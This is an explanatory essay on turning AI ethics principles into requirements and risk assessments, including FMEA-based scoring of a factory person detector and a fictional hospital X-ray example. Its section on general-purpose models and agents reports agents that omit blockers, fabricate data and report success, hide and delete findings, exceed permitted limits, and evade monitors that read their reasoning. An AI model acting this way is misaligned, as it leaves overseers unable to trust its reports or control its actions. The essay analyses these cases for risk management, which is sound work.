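The main difference is the number of values identified. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students found 54 values the platform could violate and 63 it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that the usual lists of principles are mostly about avoiding harm, so a company that follows them still can't claim its system does good.

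They also worry that lists bias their readers. In one exercise, students analysed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. A group that had read a list of principles decided that privacy was the main issue. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and concluded that customers most wanted help and would share their location to get it. The exercise was small, and the groups differed in two ways, so the visit may explain the result better than the list does. In the X-ray example, patients might care most about knowing when they will hear back, which isn't in the table.

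Starting from stakeholders has the opposite weakness, because the customers might give up privacy too easily. To address this, IEEE 7000 requires the organisation to consider existing ethical guidelines and, in Spiekermann and Winkler's account, the law when it ranks the values. That should move privacy back up the ranking, but the standard then partly relies on the same lists it withholds from stakeholders earlier.

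### VPCIO: grading a robot from A to G

In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand present a model meant to show users and regulators how well a finished system meets ethical demands. The model is called VPCIO, after its five levels: values, principles, criteria, indicators and observables. They developed it for a robot that uses AI to explore places where there may be a radiological hazard, so that emergency crews don't have to go in first.

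One line through the model runs like this:

- Value, a desirable state: well-being.
- Principle, a guide to action: enhance people's autonomy.
- Criterion, a way to carry out the principle: enhance human decision-making.
- Indicator, a question about the system: does it encourage the user to make decisions?
- Observable, one of seven possible answers, graded from A to G. The robot gets an A if it gives the operator all the relevant information, doesn't push any option and makes it just as easy to choose something it didn't suggest.

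The principles fall under three values: well-being, justice and understanding. A principle can belong to more than one value. Robustness belongs to well-being and justice, and transparency to justice and understanding. Martin and colleagues also let the demands differ between people. The operator must be able to interpret what the robot detects, while a person it finds in the danger zone mainly needs to know what the robot is for.

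An assessor combines the grades of the indicators into a grade for each criterion, and so on up to the values. The result is a label like the energy efficiency label on a fridge. Because good grades can hide a bad one, the model includes the negative anchor indicator, a question on which a poor grade fails the whole criterion, whatever the other grades are.

In a fictional case, the robot gets a D for protection against attacks, but Martin and colleagues think a robot in this role needs at least a C. The criterion therefore fails with a D. If the assessor then combines grades as usual above that level, well-being still gets a B, but if the failure carries all the way up, well-being gets a D. So the robot's label depends on a rule that a user would never see.

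Martin and colleagues think that whether a low grade carries up to the value above it should depend on the context. In their example, the robot detects people of colour with a probability of 50% and other people with a probability of 95%. Since detection may be a matter of life and death, they argue that this failure should carry up to the value of justice. For an app that swaps faces in holiday pictures and works less well for some skin colours, they think an assessor could reasonably let the other grades count, as long as the label shows the low grade for non-discrimination. This is sensible, but labels are mainly meant for comparison, and two labels with the same letter may not be comparable under this approach.

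Some of the grades also measure documentation. The D for protection against attacks means the measures are "partly defined" and that people can retrieve information about them by a set process. A developer could improve the grade by documenting the measures better, without making the robot harder to attack.

### When values conflict

Requirements that are reasonable one at a time may not fit together. In the X-ray example, every scan that moves up the queue pushes others down, and testing for equal performance means recording patients' ethnicity. Corrêa and Mönig find no fixed order of priority among such requirements. Van de Poel lists four ways to deal with a conflict, and uses the example of a car that becomes more sustainable if it is lighter and safer if it carries more equipment:

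- Optimising: put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total.
- Satisficing: set a minimum for each value and accept any design that reaches all of them.
- Respecifying: look for another adequate interpretation of one of the values that removes the clash.
- Innovating: invent a design that avoids the conflict, such as a lighter material that is just as strong.

Respecifying or innovating is worth trying first, because nobody then has to give anything up. But respecifying is easy to abuse. For example, a hospital that finds equal performance too expensive can redefine justice as using the same software for everyone.

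Conflicts between people need somewhat different treatment. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means or what it requires in a given case. They can sometimes agree on a requirement without resolving these disagreements. For example, a radiologist may want the override button for professional reasons, while a patients' group wants it for safety. Van de Poel also warns that a negotiated compromise may just reflect who has the most power, and future generations can't take part in the negotiation.

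IEEE 7000 ranks core values and, according to Spiekermann and Winkler, doesn't treat them as trade-offs. Developers can use the ranking to decide what to work on first, but it doesn't specify how much of a lower value they may give up for a small gain in a higher one. Someone still has to make that trade-off when two designs each do better on a different value.

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Vyhmeister and colleagues recommend for this, makes the trade explicit. Suppose the hospital has to choose between two models. A committee compares three values in pairs and decides that catching urgent cases is twice as important as equal performance and six times as important as clear explanations, and that equal performance is three times as important as clear explanations. The values are then in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (People's answers rarely fit together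 this neatly, and the method includes a check for how inconsistent they are.) The committee scores each model from 0 to 1 on each value, multiplies by the weights and adds up:

| | Catching urgent cases (0.6) | Equal performance (0.3) | Clear explanations (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Model B wins narrowly. If the committee had instead judged catching urgent cases three times as important as equal performance, and equal performance twice as important as explanations, the ratio would be 6 : 2 : 1 and Model A would win by 0.77 to 0.73. Both sets of answers seem reasonable, so a hospital should treat a result this close as a tie. The weights also depend on what 0 and 1 stand for, so "twice as important" means little until the committee knows how bad the worst case on each scale is.

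The bigger problem is that adding up the scores assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a lack of another, at a fixed rate. With the first set of weights, a gain of 0.05 on catching urgent cases exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 on equal performance. A third model with perfect scores for urgent cases and explanations, and 0 for equal performance, would get 0.70, only slightly behind the other two, although it has the worst possible score on justice. Many people would say that no amount of speed for most patients can make up for that.

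A hospital can limit the damage by first rejecting any model that breaks a minimum requirement, such as the 2-point limit on differences between groups, and then using weights only to choose among the rest. Vyhmeister and colleagues start their process with a screening for fundamental rights, which rules out the gravest violations in the same way. Minimums don't remove the trade-off entirely, because whoever sets the limit at 2 points rather than 1 has usually considered what they would have to give up to meet the stricter limit.

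## From trustworthiness requirements to hazards in AI components

Suppose the hospital tests its X-ray model and finds that it marks more urgent X-rays as routine for women than for men. The model has failed the justice requirement, but an engineer can't repair justice. Somebody has to work out which part of the system produces the difference, and there are at least five places to look:

- Data: the developers trained the model on too few X-rays of women.
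- Model: the training procedure rewarded accuracy across all patients, so the model gained little from getting better at a smaller group.
- Interface: the software that passes referral notes to the model cuts off long notes, and doctors at this hospital write longer notes about women.
- Hardware: the clinic that treats most of the women has an old X-ray machine that takes grainy pictures.
- Organisation: the hospital bought a model that its maker had built for screening miners, nearly all of them men.

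All five could produce the same test result. To tell them apart, the staff can change one thing at a time. If the difference disappears when they compare only X-rays from the same machine, the machine is the likely cause. If it disappears when they give the model complete notes, they should look at the software. A hazard search involves the same questions, but before anyone has noticed a difference.

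Schmitz, Akila and colleagues, in *The why and how of trustworthy AI*, name four places where a developer can act: the data, the machine learning component, the ordinary software around it, and the system's operation. Conventional tests work for the ordinary software but less well for the model, because people can't usually interpret its individual parts. When a neural network has a fault, engineers often can't trace it to anything more specific than the model as a whole.

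Some requirements apply to the organisation instead. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the EU expert group's guidelines don't specify who has to meet each requirement. For fairness, for example, the guidelines recommend a way for people to report discrimination, which only the organisation can provide, and fairness metrics, which must be calculated for the particular system.

Ruling out whole requirements in advance would shorten the search but could miss hazards. Schmitz and colleagues consider fairness irrelevant in production plants, but the factory camera that misses workers in headscarves is a counterexample. Bias in choosing suppliers is another, described by Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023) in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*. They search by stage of development rather than by component, which helps find hazards that appear late,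 such as a company's failure to retrain a model when conditions change.

### Eight sources of risk

Examining an AI system's components only helps if analysts know what can go wrong in them. In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider list eight sources of risk. They class fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control as ethical. The other five affect how reliable and robust a system is.

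A system can treat people unfairly only if its decisions affect them and it has some information that tells them apart, so analysts check these two conditions first. The unfairness can come from training data that include too few people from a group or that record biased human decisions. It can also come from the goal developers set for the system or the choice of where to use it. Measuring fairness is difficult because it has many definitions. Suppose urgent conditions are more common among the hospital's male patients. A model that catches every urgent case and raises no false alarms meets "equality of opportunity", which requires the same detection rate in each group. But it fails "statistical parity", which requires the model to call the same share of each group urgent. Schmitz and colleagues mentioned over 20 such metrics and found no official guidance on which to use for a given application.

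Machine learning puts privacy at risk because it needs a lot of data and finds connections in them. A system may identify a person by combining records that nobody had linked before, even if none of them contains a name. An attacker may also be able to extract personal training data from the finished model. If a hospital deletes its patients' X-rays after training, the hazard may therefore remain, because the model may still contain some of the information.

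The more a system does on its own, the harder it is for people to notice unexpected behaviour and stop it. A common remedy is a critic, Steimers and Schneider's term for a second device or a person who approves the system's decisions. A human critic can add hazards, for instance by reacting too slowly or misunderstanding the situation. Systems that keep learning during use are even harder to control, because their behaviour can move away from what the testers approved.

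The complexity of the task and its environment is probably the broadest source. Developers can't list every situation that a self-driving car will meet, so the specification is incomplete and the training data have to stand in for the rest. Several problems follow from this:

- Reuse: a model that recognises people in holiday photographs may not recognise workers in protective clothing.
- Data drift: the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that takes brighter pictures.
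- Concept drift: the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. If a factory speeds up a machine, a distance that used to be safe for the operator no longer is.
- Reward hacking: the system finds a way to score well that its designers didn't want. A camera system that earns points for detecting people might follow them around and miss what happens elsewhere.

Simplifying the task can remove some of this complexity. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must never grab a person. Recognising every possible person is very hard, so engineers can instead allow the arm to grip only certain workpieces, which they can describe completely.

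Lack of transparency and explainability can hide all the other problems. Steimers and Schneider call a system transparent if the right information about it reaches the right people, and explainable if it can express the main factors behind a result in a way that humans understand. A programmer can step through ordinary software to see why it made a decision, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a form that people can hardly follow. This can keep users from understanding a decision and testers from finding an error. Even when a system gives a clear explanation, that explanation can be wrong.

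Security covers ordinary attacks on computers and some that are specific to AI. An attacker can slip harmful examples into the training data, or change an input too slightly for a human to notice but enough to change the model's answer. Researchers have made models misread traffic signs by putting stickers on the signs. Steimers and Schneider add that sensor noise or failing hardware might occasionally have the same effect without an attacker.

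Hardware faults, such as a memory cell that changes value because of radiation, can affect any software, but AI models need far more calculations and data transfers than most software, so a fault has more chances to cause a failure. Developers also tend to train a model on one computer and run it on another, and a fault in either can affect the result.

The last source is technological maturity. New methods have undiscovered weaknesses, while people who use an old and reliable method may stop looking for its weaknesses.

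Steimers and Schneider checked the list against published work on quality assurance and certification, then asked whether it would have exposed the technical faults behind several fatal accidents. They found that hardware was missing and added it. This second check makes the list more credible, but it also shows that the list was still incomplete after passing the comparison with the literature. The accidents were also a much better test for safety than for ethics, because investigators of a fatal crash look for faults such as a broken sensor rather than for sources of unfairness.

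### Comparison with ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance standard on AI risk management, has a similar list but arranges it differently. According to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, the standard has one list of 11 objectives and another of seven risk sources.

| Steimers and Schneider's risk source | Place in ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Objective |
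| Privacy | Objective |
| Degree of automation and control | Risk source (level of automation) |
| Complexity of the task and environment | Risk source (complexity of environment) |
| Transparency and explainability | Objective, and a risk source if lacking |
| Security | Objective |
| System hardware | Risk source |
| Technological maturity | Risk source (technology readiness) |
| No separate category | Risk sources related to machine learning; system life cycle issues |

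The overlap is weak evidence that either list is complete, because Steimers and Schneider checked their list against work in progress at the committee that produced the standard.

The standard's arrangement is more useful for locating hazards. Treating fairness as an objective means the analyst still has to ask what threatens it, whereas an analyst who treats it as a risk source can write it in the register and feel finished, although the entry only repeats the requirement. Pairing each objective with each risk source gives 77 combinations, some of which would otherwise be easy to miss. For instance, a hospital that considers privacy together with hardware might notice that patients' scans are still on the disks of the computers it throws away.

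Steimers and Schneider's arrangement helps engineers who read only one list, because they will at least come across fairness and privacy. The standard puts both lists in annexes that DIN, the German standards institute, marks as informative in its contents list, so a company can follow the standard without using either.

### Hazards in the X-ray example

The hospital can now search for hazards behind each of its five requirements. All the figures are again fictional.

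| Principle | Hazard | Component and cause | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | At night, urgent X-rays reach the front of the queue but nobody reads them | Organisation: only one radiologist works nights | Median wait for a report, by day and by night | Falls from 60 to 36 minutes by day, but only from 150 to 141 at night |
| Non-maleficence | The model marks urgent bedside X-rays as routine | Data: few of the training pictures came from portable machines | Share of urgent X-rays marked as routine, by type of machine | 3% for fixed machines, 12% for portable ones |
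| Autonomy | An X-ray that a radiologist moved to the front drops back | Interface: the queue software sometimes saves the model's order just after the radiologist's change | Move 200 test X-rays to the front and check them an hour later | 16 have dropped back |
| Justice | The model underestimates urgency for one ethnic group | Data: the model learned from old reports whose authors took that group's cases less seriously | Share of old X-rays that the reports called routine but two radiologists now call urgent, by ethnic group | 4% of urgent cases in the largest group, 9% in the smaller one |
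| Explicability | The screen highlights a finding that had no effect on the ranking | Interface: the explanation software tends to highlight areas of high contrast | Cover the highlighted finding in 100 X-rays and run the model again | 30 keep the same place in the queue |

Several of these hazards could go undetected in the hospital's original tests. Most X-rays arrive by day, so the overall median wait could fall by the required 30% while the wait at night barely changes. The radiologists could pass the explicability test by naming the finding that the screen highlights, even when the screen highlights the wrong one. The fault in the queue is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Steimers and Schneider discuss such faults under hardware and warn that they are very hard to detect. With a failure rate of 8%, someone who tried the button five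 times would have a 66% chance (0.92⁵) of seeing no failure.

The model's errors on bedside X-rays threaten several principles. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 2,000 urgent X-rays, 1,600 from fixed machines and 400 from portable ones. The model misses 48 from each group, or 4.8% overall, which is within the 5% limit. But it misses 12% of the urgent X-rays from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds.

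Suppose that half of the 2,000 X-rays are of women, and that 300 of the women's X-rays and 100 of the men's came from portable machines. The model then misses 57 of the women's (5.7%) and 39 of the men's (3.9%). The gap of 1.8 percentage points is just within the justice limit of 2, but with samples of this size the true gap could be from about 0 to 4 points.

So the same gap in the training data delays treatment for very ill patients and probably affects women more than men. It also threatens explicability, because the screen doesn't show the radiologist that the model was trained on few images of this kind. If the register lists the hazard only under non-maleficence, the hospital may compare 4.8% with 5% and stop there. The hospital could instead send every bedside X-ray straight to a radiologist. That would prevent these misses, but it would take up radiologists' time and could lengthen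 the wait for other patients, so the hospital would have to check the beneficence target again.

Other requirements can't be traced to a single component. Human oversight depends on the screen, the radiologists' training, their workload and how often the model is right. Suppose the hospital puts 50 old urgent X-rays at the bottom of the queue every month as a test. The radiologists find 40 in the first month and 15 in the sixth. The software hasn't changed and every button still works, but the radiologists have learned that the model is usually right, so they check less. Listing "radiologists" as the faulty component would be misleading, since it is reasonable to trust a tool with a good record. Cases like this are part of why some safety engineers prefer methods such as STPA, which examines the whole system.

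Sustainability is even harder to place. Schmitz and colleagues argue that nobody can assess it from the product alone, because the environmental effect of training a model depends on how the electricity was generated. The hospital could measure how much power its computers use, but it would need the rest of the information from the energy supplier and the company that trained the model.

### Attaching requirements to interactions

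*AI Ethics Impact Assessment based on Requirement Engineering*, a 2022 workshop paper by Nitta, Ohashi and colleagues at Fujitsu, presents a second method for finding hazards. It is meant for developers who know their own system but not much about ethics. After studying past incidents, including biased recruitment software, the team assumed that each ethical risk belongs to an interaction between components of the system and the people involved with it.

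The preparation is the same for every system, so somebody has to do it only once for each set of guidelines. Nitta and colleagues arranged the EU expert group's guidelines in four levels, starting with the seven requirements and using the ALTAI checklist for the levels below. At the bottom are specific characteristics that an ethical system should have. Each of them applies to certain types of interaction, such as those between a business user and the person whom the system judges. The analyst then takes three steps:

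1. Draw a diagram of the system's components and stakeholders, with an arrow for each interaction.
2. Look up the ethical characteristics for each type of arrow. This step is mechanical.
3. For each characteristic, describe a situation in this system that would violate it. The analyst does this by hand, with examples from past incidents as a guide.

The example is a bank that screens loan applications with AI. For the arrow from the model to its result, the table lists "group fairness", meaning that differences between groups stay within a set tolerance, and the risk that the results are unfair to women. For the arrow from the loan officer to the applicant, it lists "maintenance of social trust" and the risk that the officer makes the final decision without checking whether the AI's result is fair. A search of the software's components would probably miss the second risk. The same approach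 could help the hospital, because the fading oversight is a problem with the arrow from the queue to the radiologist.

To test the method, Nitta and colleagues gave a questionnaire to eight people with experience of AI ethics case studies, three of whom researched AI fairness. The questionnaire covered nine cases from the AI Incident Database, including an offensive chatbot, a wrongful arrest after face recognition and a factory robot that hit a worker. For each risk, the participants judged whether Nitta and colleagues had attached it to the right interaction. The answers "valid" and "valid, but there are other relevant interactions" together made up more than 70% of responses.

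The participants also had to use the text of the guidelines to identify one missing risk in each case. In five of the nine cases, more than 80% found this easy. These included recruitment and photo tagging, where the participants could identify discrimination from the text. They found it harder for the factory robot, the evaluation of teachers and the screening of video interviews.

These results are encouraging but weak. The participants mostly judged links that others had drawn, which is easier than drawing them. One of the two answers counted as a success also means that the diagram is missing a link. For instance, one participant thought that a recruitment tool's lower scores for CVs with the word "women" were partly attributable to the company that supplied the training data. Nitta and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were too few, and mostly too expert, to validate a method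 for non-experts.

The method also depends heavily on the diagram. If the hospital forgets to include the night shift in it, step 2 can't identify any risks for that shift.

### General-purpose models and agents

The 2022 work on manufacturing excluded general-purpose models. A camera next to a robot arm has one task, and Steimers and Schneider's risk assessment starts by defining that task and its limits. The same general-purpose model may write software and answer questions about a rash, so its developer can't list the hazards of every use. But a company that builds a product on the model can at least define what the product is for.

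In *A Methodology for Identifying Evaluation Items for Practical Dialogue Systems*, Nakano, Takeuchi and Komatani (2026) treat any failure of a chatbot to follow common AI principles as a risk, and look for events in each component that could cause it. Their example is a simple chatbot that finds the best match for a customer's question in a database of prepared answers. It has a privacy risk, because customers may type personal information. It also has a responsibility risk, because developers and business staff write the answers together and it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. The risk of false or offensive answers is low, because people write all the answers in advance.

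If the company replaces the search with a large language model that writes its own answers, that last risk grows, because the model may contradict the database. The hazard then comes from a model that the company can't inspect and probably doesn't own, rather than from a list of answers that it can read.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by opening files and running programs. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models for this kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a developer asks an agent to check a billing program against last year's invoices. The agent can't find the invoices, so it makes up some examples and reports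 that the program works.

This mainly breaches transparency, because the developer doesn't know that the invoices were missing or that the agent used substitutes. It also undermines human oversight, because people can't step in to fix a problem they don't know about. The missing file may be nobody's fault, and the agent could have met both requirements by reporting it, even without finishing the task.

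OpenAI instead classes the behaviour as deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of the tests "Blocker Deception", and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, lists the same test directly after a section on deceptive interactions with users. None of the expert group's seven requirements is called honesty, which is understandable for a list from 2019, when few systems wrote reports on their own work. Whether an omission from such a report counts as deception matters little for the register, since the developer is misinformed either way.

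The behaviour can only partly be traced to a component. Its rate went up with the new models, so the model is the obvious candidate, and training is a plausible cause. If the training process gave higher scores to reports of finished work, leaving out an obstacle could be a form of reward hacking. But this is a guess, and nobody can point to the part of the model responsible. Instructions also matter, because OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company may therefore be able to control a hazard in a different component from the one where it arises.

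The interaction method is more useful here. The omission belongs to the arrow from the agent to the user, which suggests controls that don't require access to the model. The company could log every file that the agent failed to open and show the log next to the report, or have a second program compare the two. But an agent can choose its own tools and steps, so the analyst can't draw all the arrows in advance. A company can limit this problem by restricting which tools the agent may use.

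Rates of bad behaviour can also change completely from one model to the next. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model stays within its permitted limits when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, exceeded those limits in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A company that had measured this hazard before the upgrade would have had to measure it again afterwards. The later increase in omissions shows that an upgrade can also make a model's behaviour worse.

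High omission rates don't always indicate the same kind of hazard. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, told models that they were research agents who had made a discovery, and that their reports often leaked to the military. When the discovery was dangerous, such as a fast way to break encryption, GPT-5.6 left it out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes it also deleted the result without reporting it. This breaches transparency and takes a major decision away from humans, but it may also prevent harm. An analyst who counted omissions without reading them would treat withholding a weapon design as the same failure as not reporting that a file was missing.

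Tests may also underestimate how often agents do such things in real work, because an agent, unlike a factory camera, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A company that relies on an agent should also check a sample of its ordinary work, starting with tasks where the logs show that something went wrong.

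## Scoring and treating ethical hazards: a manufacturing example

After listing an AI system's hazards, a company has to decide which to fix and which to accept. The fullest procedure for doing this with ethical hazards is TAI-PRM (Trustworthy AI Project Risk Management). Vyhmeister and González-Castañé based it on ISO 31000 and on FMEA, an engineering method for ranking failures. They developed it in ASSISTANT, a European project on AI for production planning and control with five academic and seven industrial partners.

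*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces FMEA to a 1949 US military procedure, which Ford brought to the car industry in the mid-1970s. The catalogue includes FMEA as a way to look for ethical risks at the start of a project, because developers often discover ethical defects only in late testing, when they are expensive to fix.

### From a risk tier to a list of failures

Under TAI-PRM, a company takes these steps for each component:

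1. Confirm that the component contains AI, and work out what the AI does.
2. Classify the component by the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. The company has to change or drop an unacceptable component, and one that nobody can classify counts as unacceptable too.
3. Assign the minimum requirements for that tier.
4. Add any requirements that the component's data and its interactions with people call for, and any values of the company's own.
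5. Find the failure modes that threaten those requirements.
6. Score each failure mode.
7. Tolerate, treat, transfer or terminate the risk.
8. Record the result, choose metrics to track and keep monitoring.

The minimum requirements build up from tier to tier:

| Tier | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Limited risk | Societal and environmental well-being; transparency; technical robustness and safety |
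| High risk | All of the above; human agency and oversight; accountability |

The group took the transparency requirement from the AI Act, but added robustness to support quality and efficiency in factories, and well-being to encourage companies to think about sustainability.

The company adds fairness and privacy in step 4 if the component uses personal information or could be biased, since they aren't minimum requirements in any tier. It also checks how many decisions the component makes by itself, and may require human oversight even when the risk is limited. This keeps the list of requirements short for a component that only schedules deliveries of screws, but two of the expert group's seven requirements are included only if somebody notices that they apply.

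For step 5, the company can choose between FMEA and root cause analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its cause. TAI-PRM includes a flowchart of ten questions to help with the choice, such as whether the system is still at an early stage, whether people will have to update it and whether one failure could set off others. FMEA suits a new system better, since there may not be any failures to analyse yet.

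The failure modes fall into 11 families. Ten of them are the expert group's seven requirements with three split in two: robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, and societal and environmental well-being. The eleventh is users' values. The analyst also records what drives each failure:

- Physical: power supplies, cables, lenses, sensors, robot parts.
- Social: the values and biases of the people involved.
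- Data: poor quality, too little of it, bias or weak security.
- Interface: missing information or instructions, and careless or malicious use.
- Algorithms: the way the software solves the problem.

For example, a lack of headscarves in the training pictures would be a data driver, and a dirty lens would be a physical driver. Either could make the camera miss the same worker, but the distinction is useful because different people have to fix them.

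Analysts can start from the group's published catalogue of over 130 failure modes, drawn from the literature and from feedback in factories. Each entry has an identifier, a driver, a family, a definition and an example, and users of the group's online tool can add and share their own. This helps engineers who know their machines but have never had to think about accountability. But a long catalogue can also make people stop looking for failure modes after the last entry, and this one is mostly about factories.

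Sources differ on how much FMEA can find. Vyhmeister and González-Castañé consider it holistic because analysts trace the effects of each failure through the whole system. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* classes it as a bottom-up method that can't detect complex system-level ethical failures. Both descriptions seem fair. An analyst who starts with a broken sensor can follow the consequences a long way, but some ethical failures occur without anything breaking, as when radiologists check less because the software is usually right.

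### The formulas

The team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity (S), where 10 is the worst; occurrence (O), where 10 is the most likely; and detection (D), where 10 means that the team is least able to notice the failure. The risk priority number, or RPN, is the product of the three:

RPN = S × O × D

Suppose a camera sometimes fails to recognise workers in hooded jackets. If the team rates this failure 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, the RPN is 120 out of a possible 1,000.

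If the company has test results, it can base the occurrence score on them, for instance on the share of people the camera misses. Otherwise it has to rely on expert judgement. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which applies FMEA to AI in hospitals, advises having people from several professions do the scoring together. It also leaves existing safeguards out of the first round, so that they don't bias the scores.

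To describe a whole component with one figure, TAI-PRM has a global risk priority number, or GRPN:

GRPN = α₁ × RPN₁ + α₂ × RPN₂ + … + αₙ × RPNₙ

The weight α, called the failure mode ratio, is the number of failing conditions that belong to one failure mode divided by the total number in the system. If a component has only two failure modes, with RPNs of 100 and 300, and three quarters of the failing conditions belong to the first, the GRPN is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 300, or 150. The weights add up to 1, so the GRPN is a weighted average of the RPNs.

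A company with good failure records can also calculate a criticality number for each failure mode:

Cₘ = β × α × λ

Here λ is how often the system fails in a given period, α is again the share of those failures that belong to this mode, and β is the probability that such a failure has consequences as severe as the team assumed. Suppose a robot cell fails 20 times a year, the camera misses a person in 10% of those failures, and 5% of those misses injure somebody. The criticality number is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1, or about one injury every ten years.

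One injury in ten years is much more informative than an RPN of 120, which has no unit, because a manager can compare it with a neighbouring machine's record. The company then adds up the criticality numbers of all the component's failure modes to see how critical the component is. This only makes sense for failures of similar severity, because the sum counts an injury and a brief stoppage as one failure each.

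These hazards are hard to score because a new component has no failure records and many ethical failures are never recorded. For example, a factory logs every time a robot stops, but probably not every time a worker can't tell why it stopped.

### Tolerate, treat, transfer or terminate

The scores lead to one of four decisions, which risk managers call the four Ts:

- Tolerate: leave the component as it is, and check its status at regular intervals.
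- Treat: modify it, upgrade it or add a safeguard.
- Transfer: arrange for somebody outside to take responsibility if the failure happens.
- Terminate: stop developing or using it.

The choice depends on the RPN and the component's risk tier. A book chapter by the same two researchers, *Towards Industry 5.0 by Incorporation of Trustworthy and Human-Centric Approaches* (2024), gives these ranges:

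| Tier | Tolerate | Treat | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 1–800 | 801–1,000 | – |
| Limited risk | 1–400 | 401–1,000 | – |
| High risk | 1–200 | 201–800 | 801–1,000 |
| Unacceptable risk | – | – | 1–1,000 |

The last row expresses the screening for unacceptable systems in numbers, since no score makes such a component acceptable. The two researchers expect to refine the ranges with experience, and companies can set their own within the limits of the AI Act.

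No score leads to risk transfer, which is probably right, because whether an insurer or a supplier will take on a risk depends on contracts rather than on the score. The group also notes that there may be limits on transferring ethical risks. Even if a factory insures itself against claims from injured workers, its camera will still miss the same people.

If the company decides to treat a risk, TAI-PRM includes suggestions for most of the requirements:

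- Explainability: choose a method that suits the data. For pictures, this could be a saliency map, which marks the areas that influenced the result. For text, it could be highlighted sentences, and for tables a ranking of the most influential columns.
- Transparency: document where the data came from and how the software has changed, and report regularly on how well it performs.
- Accountability: settle in advance who answers for what. Developers are responsible for design faults, and users for faults in how they specify and operate the system. The company also decides whether a person takes part in each decision, supervises from outside or makes all the decisions.
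- Privacy: avoid collecting sensitive data, delete data early and give people someone to contact.
- Robustness: test the component in simulations, watch for anomalies and add a fail-safe.
- Environmental well-being: retrain the model only when necessary, and save the results of expensive calculations so that nobody has to run them again.

Fairness has no list of its own, so a company that finds a bias has to work out a treatment under "other requirements". The company can also look for ideas in ALTAI, the expert group's checklist, although Vyhmeister and González-Castañé think the checklist oversimplifies the ethics.

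After treating a risk, the team scores it again. It can lower the RPN by making the failure less severe, less frequent or easier to detect, and the same percentage cut in any of the three scores lowers the RPN equally. Suppose a failure has an RPN of 8 × 5 × 8, or 320. If the company adds an alarm that cuts the detection score from 8 to 2, the RPN falls to 80, although the failure happens as often as before. The lower RPN is reasonable if the alarm gives people time to act, as it might when a model slowly gets worse. But an alarm that goes off as a robot arm hits a worker does little to protect them. The team can check its choice of treatment against Guide 51's order of preference, which puts designing out the hazard first.

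### The human detection component

The published example is a component that detects human bodies and predicts what task a worker will do next. It belongs to the part of the ASSISTANT system that controls production in real time. Its three functions are seeing people, learning from data and interacting with robots. The team classed seeing and learning as limited risk and interacting as high risk, then scored only the first function.

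For a limited-risk function, the requirements were transparency, technical robustness and safety, and societal and environmental well-being. The industrial partners added no values. The team chose FMEA because the component was at an early stage, and found seven failure modes:

| Family | RPN of each failure mode | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 80, 50, 75, 25 | 57.5 |
| Transparency | 100, 200 | 150 |
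| Safety | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | 257.5 |

The 50 under robustness is for "disruptive traits", which presumably means clothing or accessories that stop the camera from recognising a person. The team scored it 2 for occurrence and 5 for both severity and detection. The team had no records to calculate failure mode ratios from, so it gave every failure mode in a family the same weight. It then added the three averages and compared the total, 257.5, with the range for limited risk. The outcome was "tolerate", so the team left the component unchanged. Each of the seven RPNs was also below the limit by itself.

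The team did not score some of the most obvious ethical concerns. Privacy isn't among the requirements, though it would seem easy to add in step 4 because the component watches people at work and predicts what they will do next. Fairness is also missing, although disruptive traits could well affect some groups of workers more than others. The team scored that failure only as a robustness problem, and the score of 50 doesn't show whether the camera misses everybody equally or mostly misses women in headscarves. The team also looked for threats to well-being and found none, but workers who dislike being watched all day might disagree.

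The camera's risk tier is also questionable. If a robot uses the camera to avoid hitting people, failing to see somebody is a failure of that high-risk function, and it seems odd to judge the camera by the more lenient range. On the high-risk range, 257.5 means "treat". In that tier, the team would also have had to look for failures of accountability and human oversight, which could only have raised the total.

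Safety engineers would want to see measurements before tolerating a failure of this kind. A white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes how to develop a dependable person detector for industrial machines. Engineers define the safety requirements, collect data, choose an algorithm and evaluate its performance, and they repeat this cycle as they improve the system. The white paper draws on ISO/PAS 8800, a recent standard for AI in road vehicles. Its approach is compatible with TAI-PRM, because a company could use such measurements for its occurrence scores. But the component in the published example was too new to have any measurements, and a safer conclusion would have been to tolerate the failure for now and score it again after testing.

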